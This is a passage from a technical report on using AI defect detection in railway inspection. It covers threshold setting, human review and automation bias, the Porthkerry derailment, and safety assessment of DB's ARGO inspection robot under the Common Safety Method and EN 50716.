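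Calibration for single clips also doesn't carry over to groups of clips. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes the same point about words and whole documents. Suppose three neighbouring clips each have a 10% chance of being missing. If they failed independently, the chance of all three being missing would be one in a thousand. But a bad sleeper or heavy traffic affects neighbouring clips together, so the real chance could be much higher.

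### Sending doubtful items to a person

In confidence-based routing, the software handles the items with clear scores and people review the rest. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds, and people review the items that score between them. On a railway, the software could send a clip that scores above the upper threshold straight to the maintenance team and clear one that scores below the lower threshold. Widening the range between the thresholds should catch more errors but will give the reviewers more work.

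The two thresholds need different standards of proof. A mistake at the upper threshold sends a team out to a sound clip, which wastes their time and exposes them to trains, while one at the lower threshold leaves a defect in the track, perhaps for months. Routing findings by score also fails to catch errors to which the software gives a confident score. For example, a stick lying where a clip should be may score as a very good clip, and no reviewer will see it.

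Some classifiers can give "uncertain" as an answer. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses a method called conformal prediction to do this for track circuits, which detect trains electrically through the rails. The engineers first decide how often they can accept a wrong answer, say 1% of the time. They then run the trained classifier on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, and find the score that the true answer reaches in all but 1% of cases. In service, the software lists every answer that reaches that score. A single entry is a confident diagnosis, but even a list of several narrows the search, which helps most early in a fault, when different faults produce similar signals.

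For track images, a clip listed as both "sound" and "missing" would go to a reviewer. But the 99% guarantee is an average over all items, so, like overall accuracy, it can hold even if the software misses every rare defect. The railway needs a separate guarantee for the defective items, which requires plenty of labelled defects. If mud or snow covers a clip, a reviewer can't see it in the picture either, so the software should report it as not inspected so that someone goes to look.

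*AI-assisted rail defect verification with human-in-the loop assurance* (2026), published by the technology company NCS, describes a railway example. NCS's software examines video from cameras on trains, applies fixed rules to low-confidence detections and sends "prioritized anomalies" to people. NCS reports "detection accuracy" above 85% across more than 25 defect types, and far fewer unnecessary reviews. This is the supplier's own account of a deployment in a "controlled environment", and it doesn't name the railway. No operator appears to have published its own version.

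NCS writes that people approve all safety-critical decisions, but doesn't explain what happens to a low-confidence detection after the rules are applied. If a rule dismisses the detection, the software has made that decision.

### Separate thresholds for different defects

A single figure like NCS's 85% can hide a complete failure on one type of defect. In a hypothetical test set of 950 chipped sleepers and 50 broken rails, software that finds 860 of the chipped sleepers and none of the broken rails has an overall recall of 86%. The overall figure mostly reflects the common defects, which are often the least dangerous.

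The Northeast Corridor results show why using one setting for every type of defect works badly even without such a failure. Going from ten false alarms a mile to two reduced recall by about three percentage points for fasteners and chipped sleepers, but by seven for crumbling sleepers. An engineer could accept the strict setting for chipping and keep the sensitive one for crumbling. The researchers also counted only sleepers with damage over at least 10% of the visible area, because their method was unreliable below that. This was in effect a second threshold, for severity, and anyone using the recall figures needs to know about it.

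An engineer can set thresholds according to the consequences of a miss, with the lowest threshold for defects that could derail a train before the next inspection. The threshold can also depend on the condition of nearby components. A clip that scores 0.3 for "missing" may not need review on its own, but it does if reviewers have confirmed that the clips on both sides are missing.

### How thresholds go wrong

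In practice, staffing often determines the threshold. Gibert and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which is that an operator can handle only so many false alarms, so the designer picks a setting that stays within that limit. The concern is legitimate, because reviewers who face thousands of false alarms become less careful. But if a manager raises the threshold to clear a backlog, the railway accepts more missed defects, and perhaps nobody has worked out how many. The responsible engineer should see an estimate of the additional misses and compare that option with alternatives such as hiring reviewers or putting patrols back on part of the line.

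Developers can also choose a threshold on the same images that they use to report recall, and almost any classifier can find every known defect if the threshold is low enough. Unusually, *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) discloses that its developers chose their threshold this way. They set it low enough to flag all 20 defective images in a set of 249, and the first stage of their system also flagged 49.3% of the sound ones. They point out that 20 out of 20 is therefore not an independent estimate of recall.

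A supplier may change the threshold without asking, perhaps as a favour to a customer who has complained about false alarms. It can also change the threshold's effect by retraining the model. The same clip may then score 0.7 instead of 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 no longer flags it. Network Rail's tender notice requires its approval for new technology, but doesn't make clear whether a new threshold or a retrained model would count.

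The approval should therefore name the software version, the track and the defect types as well as the threshold, and give the expected number of misses and candidates for each defect type. An invented entry might read: "Version 4.2, missing clips, concrete sleepers: threshold 0.8, expected to miss 5 in 100 and to flag 10 sound clips per 1,000." The engineer signs the approval, and any change to the version, the cameras or the threshold requires a new signature. If the supplier controls the settings remotely, the railway also needs its own log of them. Otherwise, it may learn of a change only when the number of candidates drops.

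## Making the engineer's review a real check

Somebody has to review the candidates that pass the threshold and remove the false alarms. The real defects may need anything from an entry in next year's work plan to an immediate stop on trains, and the software seldom has the information needed to determine which.

### What judgement adds after detection

After the software flags an item, people still have to decide whether the defect is real, how serious it is at that location, how fast it may get worse, and what to do about it. In a system like PLPR, a reviewer decides from images whether the defect is real, and the responsible engineer decides the rest.

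An engineer who knows the equipment can recognise many false alarms. *Human-Automation Teaming in Track Inspection* (France-Peterson, Multer and Melnik, 2023), a study for FRA, mentions a leaf blowing past a sensor, and a geometry system that reports wide gauge at a frog, the part of a set of points where two rails cross. The severity of a defect depends on its surroundings. Inspectors sometimes find several conditions in one place that are each within their limits but together amount to a problem. How quickly a defect worsens depends on the traffic, as it did with the screws at Audenshaw.

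The engineer can then order a repair, restrict train speeds or close the line. A speed restriction can work because the limits on track geometry are looser for slower trains. Some US geometry systems report a "two-class drop", meaning the track would be within limits if the railway lowered the track's speed class by two. The restriction gives the railway time to make a repair, but the defect may keep growing. If the engineer can't name a speed at which the track would be safe, closing the line is the only defensible choice.

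### Porthkerry: a defect the railway knew about

On 2 October 2014 a rail collapsed under a loaded coal train at Porthkerry in South Wales, and the last two wagons derailed. Nobody was hurt. Network Rail had confirmed the defect nine weeks earlier, according to RAIB's *Derailment at Porthkerry, South Wales* (2015). The inspection followed the same sequence of flagging, checking and deciding as a camera system, but without a classifier. A test train recorded ultrasonic data, a contractor's analysts picked out suspected defects, and Network Rail's testers checked them on foot.

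The defect was a vertical split running along the inside of the rail. Ultrasonic probes on top of the rail easily miss such a crack because they meet it edge-on, but a probe held against the side detects it well. In December 2013 an analyst reported a suspected split, giving its starting point but not its length. A tester checked 22 yards either side of that point, as the standard required, and rejected the finding. The piece of rail that later broke began 27 yards from the reported starting point.

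The test train found the split again in April 2014. This time the tester noticed that the signal from the bottom of the rail dropped out now and then, but never for the 50 mm that would have required a test from the side. The tester rejected this finding too, again without testing the piece that broke.

On 23 July, an engineer standing in for a colleague on leave noted "flat spots and bulging" and proposed a new rail within 12 months. Bulging can be a sign of a split, but the engineer didn't think it was in this case. The colleague never saw the report, so the work didn't reach the planning system.

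A week later, a team monitoring surface cracks tested the rail from the side and confirmed the split. If the rail head had spread by 2 mm or showed cracks, the standard required an immediate 20 mph speed limit and a new rail within seven days. Otherwise it required only a retest every 104 weeks. Network Rail's Wales Route had a stricter rule, which required replacement within 52 weeks. The inspector measured less than 2 mm of spread and saw no cracks, so the 52-week deadline applied.

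That inspection was weak evidence that the split was stable. A lip of metal along the rail head obscured any widening. The crack had reached the surface underneath the head, where investigators later struggled to see it with the naked eye. Corrosion suggested that parts of it had been open for months.

The standard was based on long experience of splits that had stayed dormant for decades. But this rail was second-hand, had probably come from a lightly used line, and now carried slow, heavy coal trains on the inside of a curve. Network Rail's records dated it to 1977, although the marks on the rail showed 1966. The confirmed split was a clue to the mistake, because splits of this kind don't occur in rails made after 1976. An engineer who asked why a 1977 rail had one might then have asked where the rail had come from.

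The last warning came on 30 August, when a grinding contractor reported that the rail was "very thin in places" and referred to photographs that were missing from the email. The engineer responsible for rail management tried to get the photographs but couldn't. One of them showed a dark band where the rail head had started to collapse, 33 days before the derailment. When an engineer can't get the evidence, slowing the trains until it arrives is still an option.

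### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the software's answer despite evidence against it. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

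| Radiologists | Correct grades, suggestion right | Correct grades, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers chose a rating of unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, down from 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30, but there were only three of them.

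Railway reviewers also judge still images with a suggestion on the screen, so some of this effect probably carries over. It is likely to be weaker for judging whether a clip is missing, which usually has a yes-or-no answer, than for choosing a grade on a scale. The closest railway equivalent to the mammogram grades is a severity or repair deadline that the software proposes. Warning reviewers to be careful may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

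### False alarms, rare defects and lost skill

Reviewers can also reject too many findings. The best railway evidence is FRA's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), based on tests in Virginia and Texas. At each site, four inspectors rode in a road-rail vehicle and pressed a button wherever they suspected a problem. Four experts from the supplier of a geometry system reviewed its findings as charts and removed those they thought were false. An independent consultant then established what was actually wrong with the track.

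The inspectors missed 57% of the problems and raised false alarms at 8% of the sound locations. The geometry system and its editors missed 66% and raised false alarms at 0.7%. FRA had expected the system and its editors to do better, because a second look at the same problem could in theory raise sensitivity by 44%. It found no overall difference in sensitivity and concluded that the editing wasn't a true second look.

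The editors can't fairly be blamed for every miss, because many of the problems, such as raised spikes and worn rail surfaces, hardly affect the geometry, so the system had little chance of finding them. The study also didn't compare the edited findings with the unedited ones, so it can't show how many real defects the editors threw out. It does show that the team kept false alarms very low but missed many problems.

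FRA explained this with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell defects from sound track from their readiness to say "defect". The best point at which to say it is

β = (value of passing a sound item + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of finding a defect + cost of a miss) × (number of sound items ÷ number of defective items)

The reviewer calls an item defective when the picture is at least β times as likely if the item is defective as if it is sound. If the first fraction equals one, β is 1 when half the candidates are real and 99 when one in 100 is. At 99, a sensible reviewer will reject a candidate even if the picture looks rather like a missing clip. β should be lower when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it won't be if managers complain about wasted site visits and nobody hears about the misses. FRA suspected such pressures but had no evidence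 of them, and declined to call the misses human error. ORR's *Human Factors and Ergonomics* warns that people who have to make up for design flaws may get the blame.

The threshold therefore affects the reviewers as well as the list. After many false alarms, they expect the next alert to be false too, and France-Peterson and colleagues warn that people who trust a system too little will disregard it. When software is very accurate, people can trust it too much and stop reacting to its occasional mistakes. Network Rail's clamp filter removed most of the false alarms, so it may have replaced too little trust with too much. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists, whose standards may shift without their noticing when software fills their list with likely cancers.

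Skill fades more slowly. Inspectors learn to recognise bad track over years in the field, and France-Peterson and colleagues expect fewer visits to mean less practice and fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues, though they didn't measure the loss of skill. *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021), a study of three US passenger railroads, stressed hands-on training. For reviewers, that would mean regular days on the track.

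### RSSB's principles applied to a review screen

The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a British industry body, has published seven principles for designing AI around the people who use it. *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, 2025) bases them on 187 papers, mainly about cars, healthcare and aviation, and on interviews with experts. The last column below applies the principles to track images and is not RSSB's work.

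| Principle | Meaning | On a review screen |
|---|---|---|
| User empowerment | Divide the work to suit human strengths and limits | Software sorts the images; people judge doubtful ones in short sessions |
| Ongoing capability development | Keep people competent as the AI changes | Reviewers learn what the maintenance team found on site |
| Collaborative human-AI teamwork | Treat the AI as an active partner | Reviewers can correct the defect type or add a defect that the software missed |
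| Transparency and explainability | Let users understand the AI and step in | The screen shows what triggered the flag and lists what the software doesn't check |
| Calibrated trust | Rely on the AI as much as it deserves | The screen shows how many recent candidates of this type were real |
| Ethical awareness | Respect social norms and address bias | Managers explain how they will use data on reviewers' speed |
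| Proactive organisational readiness | Prepare staff and organisation beforehand | The railway hires enough reviewers before the launch |

The principles are hard to disagree with, so they give little help in choosing between two designs, and RSSB has yet to try them on real railway applications. Leach's *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors* includes an imagined example from RSSB's head of human factors. A safety officer notices that a platform camera system keeps flagging people in hoodies, and reports it. The investigators can see which features the AI used, so they find and correct the fault. A track reviewer who notices that the software flags every weld needs the same way to report the pattern, as well as being able to reject the flags one at a time.

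Leach's *Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people* also recommends giving users a confidence rating, which helps only if the ratings are calibrated.

### Designing the review

If reviewers record their opinion before seeing the software's verdict, the verdict can't influence it. The experiments on mammograms and brain scans didn't test this order, but they show how far a suggestion can move people, so the extra step seems worthwhile where the software proposes a severity. It helps less where the software only filters items, because reviewers know that it flagged everything in the queue. Mixing in some items that the software cleared would hide which ones it flagged, but it would also make defects rarer in the queue and so push reviewers towards "no".

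Highlighting the part of the image that led to the AI's verdict appears to help reviewers. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that experts given heatmaps did better than experts given only a black-box verdict. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL have a method that marks the pixels showing cracks in concrete sleepers. But a highlight also draws attention away from the rest of the image. A box around a missing clip at Audenshaw would have given nobody a reason to look at the screws next to it. Reviewers should first see the whole image without marks, and they should be able to turn the highlight off.

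Engineers also need the neighbouring images and the history of the site. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) concludes from earlier studies that professionals are especially prone to follow wrong advice when they have little information to question it with. The neighbouring images show whether other clips are missing too, and a picture from last month shows whether the damage is growing. *Use of deep convolutional neural networks and change detection technology* describes software that automatically compares repeat runs and recognises fasteners and spikes with more than 98% accuracy.

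The time allowed for review also matters. In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, expert inspectors with two minutes for a simulated inspection found about 19–41% of the defects, against 50–90% in earlier studies. The researchers partly blamed the time limit. Even without a time limit, engine-blade inspectors in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* found the job tedious and tiring. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. That task was different from defect review, but half an hour is a reasonable first guess for the length of a review session.

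A second reviewer can reduce or increase the number of missed defects, depending on how the railway handles disagreements. Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of real defects, independently. If the railway acts when either reviewer confirms a defect, it misses 1% of them. If it acts only when both confirm, it misses 19%. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer. Second reviews are best spent on rejected candidates that, if real, could derail a train.

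Reviewers should be able to order a site visit without permission from the manager paying for it. The engine-blade inspectors tilted their heads to try to see round the blade in flat pictures, and wanted to rub off the dirt with their fingers. A track reviewer looking at a muddy clip has the same problem. But a visit can also fail, as both visits at Porthkerry did, so the order has to specify which length of track to examine and how.

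The reason for a rejection should be just as specific. It should say "tested 22 yards either side, from the top only" rather than "not confirmed", so that a reader can see what wasn't tested. After the derailment, the Wales Route rechecked a year's worth of suspected splits that testers hadn't confirmed, this time covering 44 yards either side. It found two more real splits, both beyond the original 22 yards. If a rejected finding appears again on the next run, a different person should examine it with a different test.

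### Signs that review has become a formality

The rate at which reviewers agree with the software can't distinguish good review from bad, though managers often look at it first. In an invented example, the software flags 1,000 possible defects, of which 980 are real. A perfect reviewer confirms those and rejects the other 20, which gives 98% agreement. A reviewer who rejects every fiftieth item without looking also reaches 98%, but throws out about 20 real defects. A reviewer who confirms everything agrees 100% of the time and is still correct on 98% of the items.

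It is more suspicious if a reviewer never rejects a detection, particularly if maintenance teams keep finding nothing wrong with the clips they are sent to fix. Teams had this problem to some extent with PLPR, although debris can fool a careful reviewer too. Other warning signs are that a reviewer gives the same reason for every rejection, never orders a site visit or never changes the severity proposed by the software.

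How a reviewer's speed varies between items is more useful to know than their average speed. Two seconds may be enough to confirm that a clip is plainly missing, but it is too short to compare five neighbouring images and last month's picture. Careful reviewers slow down on doubtful items, so someone who spends four seconds on every item probably isn't examining the difficult ones. Speeding up suddenly when a backlog builds up is also a bad sign.

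The railway can test the review by slipping images with known answers into the queue, both real defects and convincing false alarms, and counting the mistakes. It can also give a sample of decided items to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. Disagreement between the reviewers won't always mean carelessness. One specialist told France-Peterson and colleagues that inspectors themselves differ over which sleepers are bad.

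### When more review makes things worse

Some engineers will object that each human check is another chance to discard a real defect, and that defects grow while they await review. The objection has some support in medicine, where five professional societies note in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether pairing a person with an AI improves accuracy.

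Whether the objection holds depends largely on precision. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real defects and correctly rejects 80% of false alarms (these figures are also invented). If 100 of 1,000 candidates are real, the review misses five defects and avoids 720 wasted visits. If 950 are real, it misses about 48 defects and avoids only 40 wasted visits. In the second case, the railway would do better to send the candidates straight to the maintenance team, provided the team can handle the extra visits and the track is reasonably safe to reach.

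The delay caused by an engineer's review matters most for defects that could derail the next train. For these, the railway can slow or stop trains first and review the finding afterwards, much as US rules let certain track geometry findings stand unless a qualified person rejects them. Delay is a weaker objection to reviewing first when the engineer must decide how serious a defect is, because acting on every finding at once would close lines for faults that can safely wait.

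Porthkerry partly supports the objection, because a human check twice removed a correct ultrasonic finding. But even if the tester had confirmed the split in December 2013 and found no visible spreading, the Wales Route's rule would have allowed the rail to stay in the track until December 2014, more than two months after it broke.

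## Assessing the risk and building the safety argument

Once a railway has chosen the software's role, set the threshold and designed the review, it must still show that the whole arrangement is safe enough to use. It does this with a safety argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the European Union and Britain, the law also prescribes a procedure for assessing the risk of a significant change, the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment (CSM-RA).

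### The steps of the Common Safety Method

According to ORR (2018), the method covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. It therefore applies to a new way of inspecting trains, even if the trains themselves do not change. The company making the change works through six steps. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024), a white paper on a Deutsche Bahn (DB) project, describes most of them, and the rest come from the regulation, EU 402/2013.

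1. Define the system: its purpose, functions and boundaries, what it connects to and the conditions it works in.
2. Decide whether the change is significant for safety. If it isn't, the company records its reasons and manages the risk through its ordinary safety procedures.
3. Identify the hazards, using a team with a wide range of expertise, and enter them all in a hazard log.
4. Unless a hazard's risk is broadly acceptable already, show that it is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system or estimating the risk explicitly. The measures that control the risk become safety requirements.
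5. Demonstrate that the system meets those requirements. If a measure proves inadequate or a new hazard turns up, assess the risk again.
6. Have an independent assessment body check how the company applied the method and whether the results are sound.

The company then declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards. It can disagree with the assessment body, but it has to document why.

An engineer assessing a robot that inspects high-speed trains might answer five of the regulation's six criteria for a significant change as follows. The consequences of failure are severe because a missed crack could derail a train. The method is new to the railway, and it is complex because a vehicle, cameras, software and reviewers must work together. Monitoring is hard because nobody normally looks at the cleared items. The railway can reverse the change only while it still has enough qualified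 inspectors.

The remaining criterion is whether several small changes add up to a significant one. A railway might first introduce the software as an extra check, which hardly raises the risk. It might then lengthen the interval between human inspections a little each year, eventually replacing the inspector through steps that each looked insignificant.

### The ARGO robot

Qualified staff at DB Fernverkehr, DB's long-distance operator, visually inspect each high-speed train before it has run a set maximum distance. The company aims to automate part of this work on the outer shell and the bogies, the frames that carry the wheels, through its ARGO project. It hopes this will reduce the time staff spend walking around the depot and make their work safer.

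The ARGO robot inspects the underside of a train standing on a maintenance track or siding. It has five cameras, one of them on an arm that rotates 360 degrees and tilts 180. By December 2024 the supplier had delivered a prototype that a person could steer from a tablet, and the project had tried out its movement in several workshops. The supplier was still developing a version that would drive and take pictures by itself.

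Conventional image processing can usually detect parts with the wrong dimensions. For dents, cracks, tears and discoloured parts, Walter and Hegemann suggest anomaly detection, because DB couldn't realistically collect enough pictures of defects. In the type they describe, a neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers that represent its shapes and textures. Pictures of undamaged equipment produce similar lists, and a new picture's score is the distance between its list and theirs. In their example, a torn electrical connection scored high. A hairline crack might change the numbers less than a splash of mud does, so that result is poor evidence that the method can detect cracks.

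ARGO's later progress is hard to follow because two robots share the name. *Definition of Use Cases, including Innovation, Business Assessment, KPIs definition and roadmap* (Villalmanzo Resusta, Borinato and colleagues, 2025) describes an ARGO project led by FS, the Italian state railway group. The project planned field tests in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands around the end of 2025. It aimed for readiness level 6 on a nine-level scale, which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions but is well short of routine use. The example tasks were checking whether parts were present, measuring brake pads and spotting leaks, which are all easier than finding cracks.

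Europe's Rail, the EU body that funds the research, credits ARGO to the Italian train operator Trenitalia and the university Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna on its current project page, *FP3*, which doesn't mention DB's vehicle. It scheduled the project's final event for 27 October 2026. DB doesn't appear to have published a completed safety argument or announced that its robot has replaced any inspection, so its white paper is best read as a plan for a safety argument.

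### Three ways to accept a risk

Following a code of practice is usually the easiest way to show that a system is safe enough, because other engineers have already decided what that requires. DB worked with a research institute to review rulebooks for machine learning in image processing, including some from the car, medical, aviation and rail industries. Many were still drafts, and the published ones covered only parts of the work. ARGO's status under the EU AI Act was unsettled, and the Act gave too little technical detail.

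DB found no suitable reference system either. Such a system needs similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions, and a long record of use. Walter and Hegemann considered a Finnish scanner that looks for loose bolts, leaks and broken springs on trains, and a Swiss train with cameras that look for rail defects. They concluded that both assist inspectors but neither has proved reliable enough to replace them entirely. DB Cargo has since begun a trial of underfloor cameras for freight wagons, but these are also meant to support inspection.

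They don't discuss PLPR, the clearest precedent for replacing human inspection with cameras. PLPR probably wouldn't have qualified, because looking for missing clips from a moving train is too different from looking for cracks in a bogie.

That left explicit risk estimation, in which the company works out how a failure could lead to an accident and how likely each step is. For a cracked bogie, a simple version is

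derailments a year = dangerous cracks a year × share missed × chance that a missed crack breaks before anyone finds it × chance that a break derails the train

Suppose a fleet develops four dangerous cracks a year and one break in five derails a train. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Inspection | Share missed | Missed cracks that break before anyone finds them | Expected derailments |
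|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 10% | 5% | One in 250 years |
| Software that often finds a missed crack on the next run | 5% | 5% | One in 500 years |
| Software that keeps missing the same crack | 5% | 50% | One in 50 years |

In both software rows, the software misses half as many cracks as the inspectors do. But if it keeps missing the same ones, the risk of derailment is five times as high as with inspectors. An engineer who compared only recall would approve the software in either case. Inspectors can also keep missing the same crack, for example behind a bracket, so the 5% in the first row needs evidence too.

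DB still plans to use the inspectors as a benchmark. Its safety requirements include a shadow trial, based on the principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

### ARGO's hazard log

The ARGO team looked for failures in the system, its operation and the organisation around it. When a hazard involving AI posed an unacceptable risk, they assigned the hazard to one of 12 groups, and they derived safety requirements for each group. DB has published only some of these requirements, so the questions below are illustrative.

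| Group | A question it might cover |
|---|---|
| Software development life cycle | If the system loses a picture, does it raise an alarm or treat the part as sound? |
| Model development | Can the supplier reproduce the model from its records? |
| Dataset quality | Do pictures of the same crack appear in both the training and the test data? |
| Synthetic data | Do artificial defects look like real ones? |
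| Image coverage | Do the pictures show every surface where a crack can start? |
| Image quality | Are they sharp enough to show a hairline crack? |
| Labelling | Would two qualified people label a picture the same way? |
| Testing | How many examples of each dangerous defect did the test include? |
| Information overflow | Can the reviewers cope with the number of candidates? |
| Shadow experiment | Does the robot find what inspectors find on the same trains? |
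| Deployment strategy | Which human inspections stop, and when? |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice if recall fell? |

The supplier has to show that it meets the requirements. It can't test every combination of conditions, because ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million. Walter and Hegemann suggest choosing tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes a few dozen tests in this example. They cite case studies in which many failures came from one condition or a combination of two. But those studies covered conventional software, and a learned model might fail only when a part is wet, rusty and badly lit.

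### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how dependable a safety function has to be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026) lists the range of hazard rates for each level. A SIL 1 function may fail dangerously once in every 100,000 to one million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function may fail dangerously about once in 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous operation. On the Copenhagen metro, for example, speed control was SIL 4 and door control SIL 3.

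Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, argue that AI models fall short of these rates because developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. The comparison mixes two measures, since accuracy is the share of items classified correctly and a hazard rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Converting one to the other for an inspection depends on how often defects occur. If dangerous cracks appear once in 100,000 hours and the software misses 5% of them, it makes one dangerous miss in two million hours, which is in the SIL 2 range.

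That wouldn't make it SIL 2 software, because a stronger bogie would halve the number of cracks and improve the figure without any change to the software. Engineers also can't wait two million hours to count the misses, so for software a SIL mainly determines how rigorously the developers have to work.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also write that railways currently use AI only where it isn't critical to safety. Whether that is true depends on what counts as critical, because Network Rail's clamp filter uses deep learning to select which suspected damage a reviewer sees.

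### Why DB applied EN 50716

The European standard EN 50716 (2023) covers software for signalling and for equipment on board trains. ARGO is neither, but DB's safety department decided to apply the standard. The team had considered ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, but found it too general for such a complex system.

DB reasoned that the robot acts as a "discrete train sensor", which checks safety-relevant parts at fixed distances instead of continuously. If an onboard sensor were used to detect cracks, its software would have to meet EN 50716, and a crack the robot misses in the depot is just as dangerous as one missed by an onboard sensor. The reasoning is sound, and the robot's misses may be worse, because the train can run a long way before the next inspection.

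The requirements of EN 50716 depend on the SIL, which Walter and Hegemann don't give for ARGO. The supplier must use every method the standard marks as mandatory at that level and justify omitting any it marks as highly recommended. The methods include coding standards, performance tests and defensive programming, which means writing code that handles unexpected inputs safely. An independent assessor then checks the supplier's compliance.

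### What a software standard can show about a learned model

EN 50716 is well suited to the ordinary code around the model, which moves the camera, stores the pictures, compares scores with the threshold and sends candidates to reviewers. Errors in this code can be as dangerous as a poor model. For example, if a camera fails and the program records "no defect found" for the missing picture, even an accurate model cannot detect a crack there. Defensive programming and careful testing help prevent such errors.

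Conventional software testing often measures code coverage, the share of the program's instructions that the tests have run, but this can't show that a model recognises cracks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guide to AI in safety functions, warns that the measure doesn't work for learned models. A model stores what it has learned in numerical parameters that no programmer wrote. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every picture, so one photograph of a clean bogie could give nearly complete coverage.

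Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that assessors normally compare software with a specification of what it should do, and learned models generally lack one. An engineer can specify that a track gauge above 1,460 mm must raise an alarm, but nobody can define in pixels what every dangerous crack looks like, so developers use examples instead.

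Some mathematical proofs do apply to learned models. Let x be an image, f(x) the software's answer and δ a change to the image. A robustness certificate of size c guarantees that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ smaller than c

A picture's certificate guarantees that slight noise in the picture can't change the software's answer. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest sending a picture to a person when its certificate is too small, which would be useful for borderline cases. But the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the software has cleared a cracked bogie, it will still clear it with a little noise added.

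### One branch of the argument

DB sets out its argument in goal structuring notation, a tree diagram with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches. It hasn't published the full trees. A branch for cracked bogies might run as follows, with each line depending on the one below it:

1. Missed cracks do not raise the risk of derailment compared with human inspection.
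2. The robot and its reviewers leave no more dangerous cracks in service than the inspectors did.
3. The software flags the dangerous cracks that appear in its pictures.
4. The software flagged such cracks in tests, and the test cracks resemble those that will occur in service.
5. The evidence is the test results, a record of where each test crack came from, and a materials specialist's comparison of the test cracks with real ones.

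Other branches of the safety argument would need evidence that the pictures cover the whole bogie, that reviewers confirm what the software flags, and that the software doesn't keep missing the same crack. Claim 2 also requires an estimate of how many cracks inspectors miss, which Walter and Hegemann say is hard to obtain.

The second half of claim 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Pictures of real breakages are scarce, so DB expects to rely partly on artificial ones. The software might find every crack drawn on a picture or sawn into a scrap bogie, yet miss a real fatigue crack that is tightly closed and full of dirt. Adding a thousand more sawn cracks would make the test results look stronger without showing that the software can find real ones. A few real cracks from withdrawn bogies would be more convincing.

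The diagram makes such gaps easier to find but doesn't measure them. A branch looks equally complete whether the evidence at its end is weak or strong, so a reviewer has to ask at each step how the upper claim could be false even if the lower one is true.

### RSSB's toolkit and the available standards

RSSB has built an AI Change Toolkit to help British railway companies apply the Common Safety Method to AI. According to RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail*, users first answer open questions to help define the change, then questions based on the method's criteria for significance to help assess it. The toolkit then directs them to guidance on the concerns they have raised.

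RSSB completed a proof-of-concept version of the toolkit in 2025. A follow-on project, RSSB's *Enabling AI solutions through further development of the toolkit for AI change*, is due to finish in 2026. The toolkit should help a company notice early that it has no monitoring plan, for example. It isn't meant to establish whether a classifier finds enough cracks, and an assessment body couldn't accept a completed questionnaire as evidence that the classifier does.

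Several standards and guides cover parts of the problem. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues and Adelard list the main ones.

| Document | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Railway software | Published 2023 |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Defining the conditions in which a railway AI system is designed to work | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, for any industry | Published 2024, as guidance |
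| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject in more detail | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Published 2024 |

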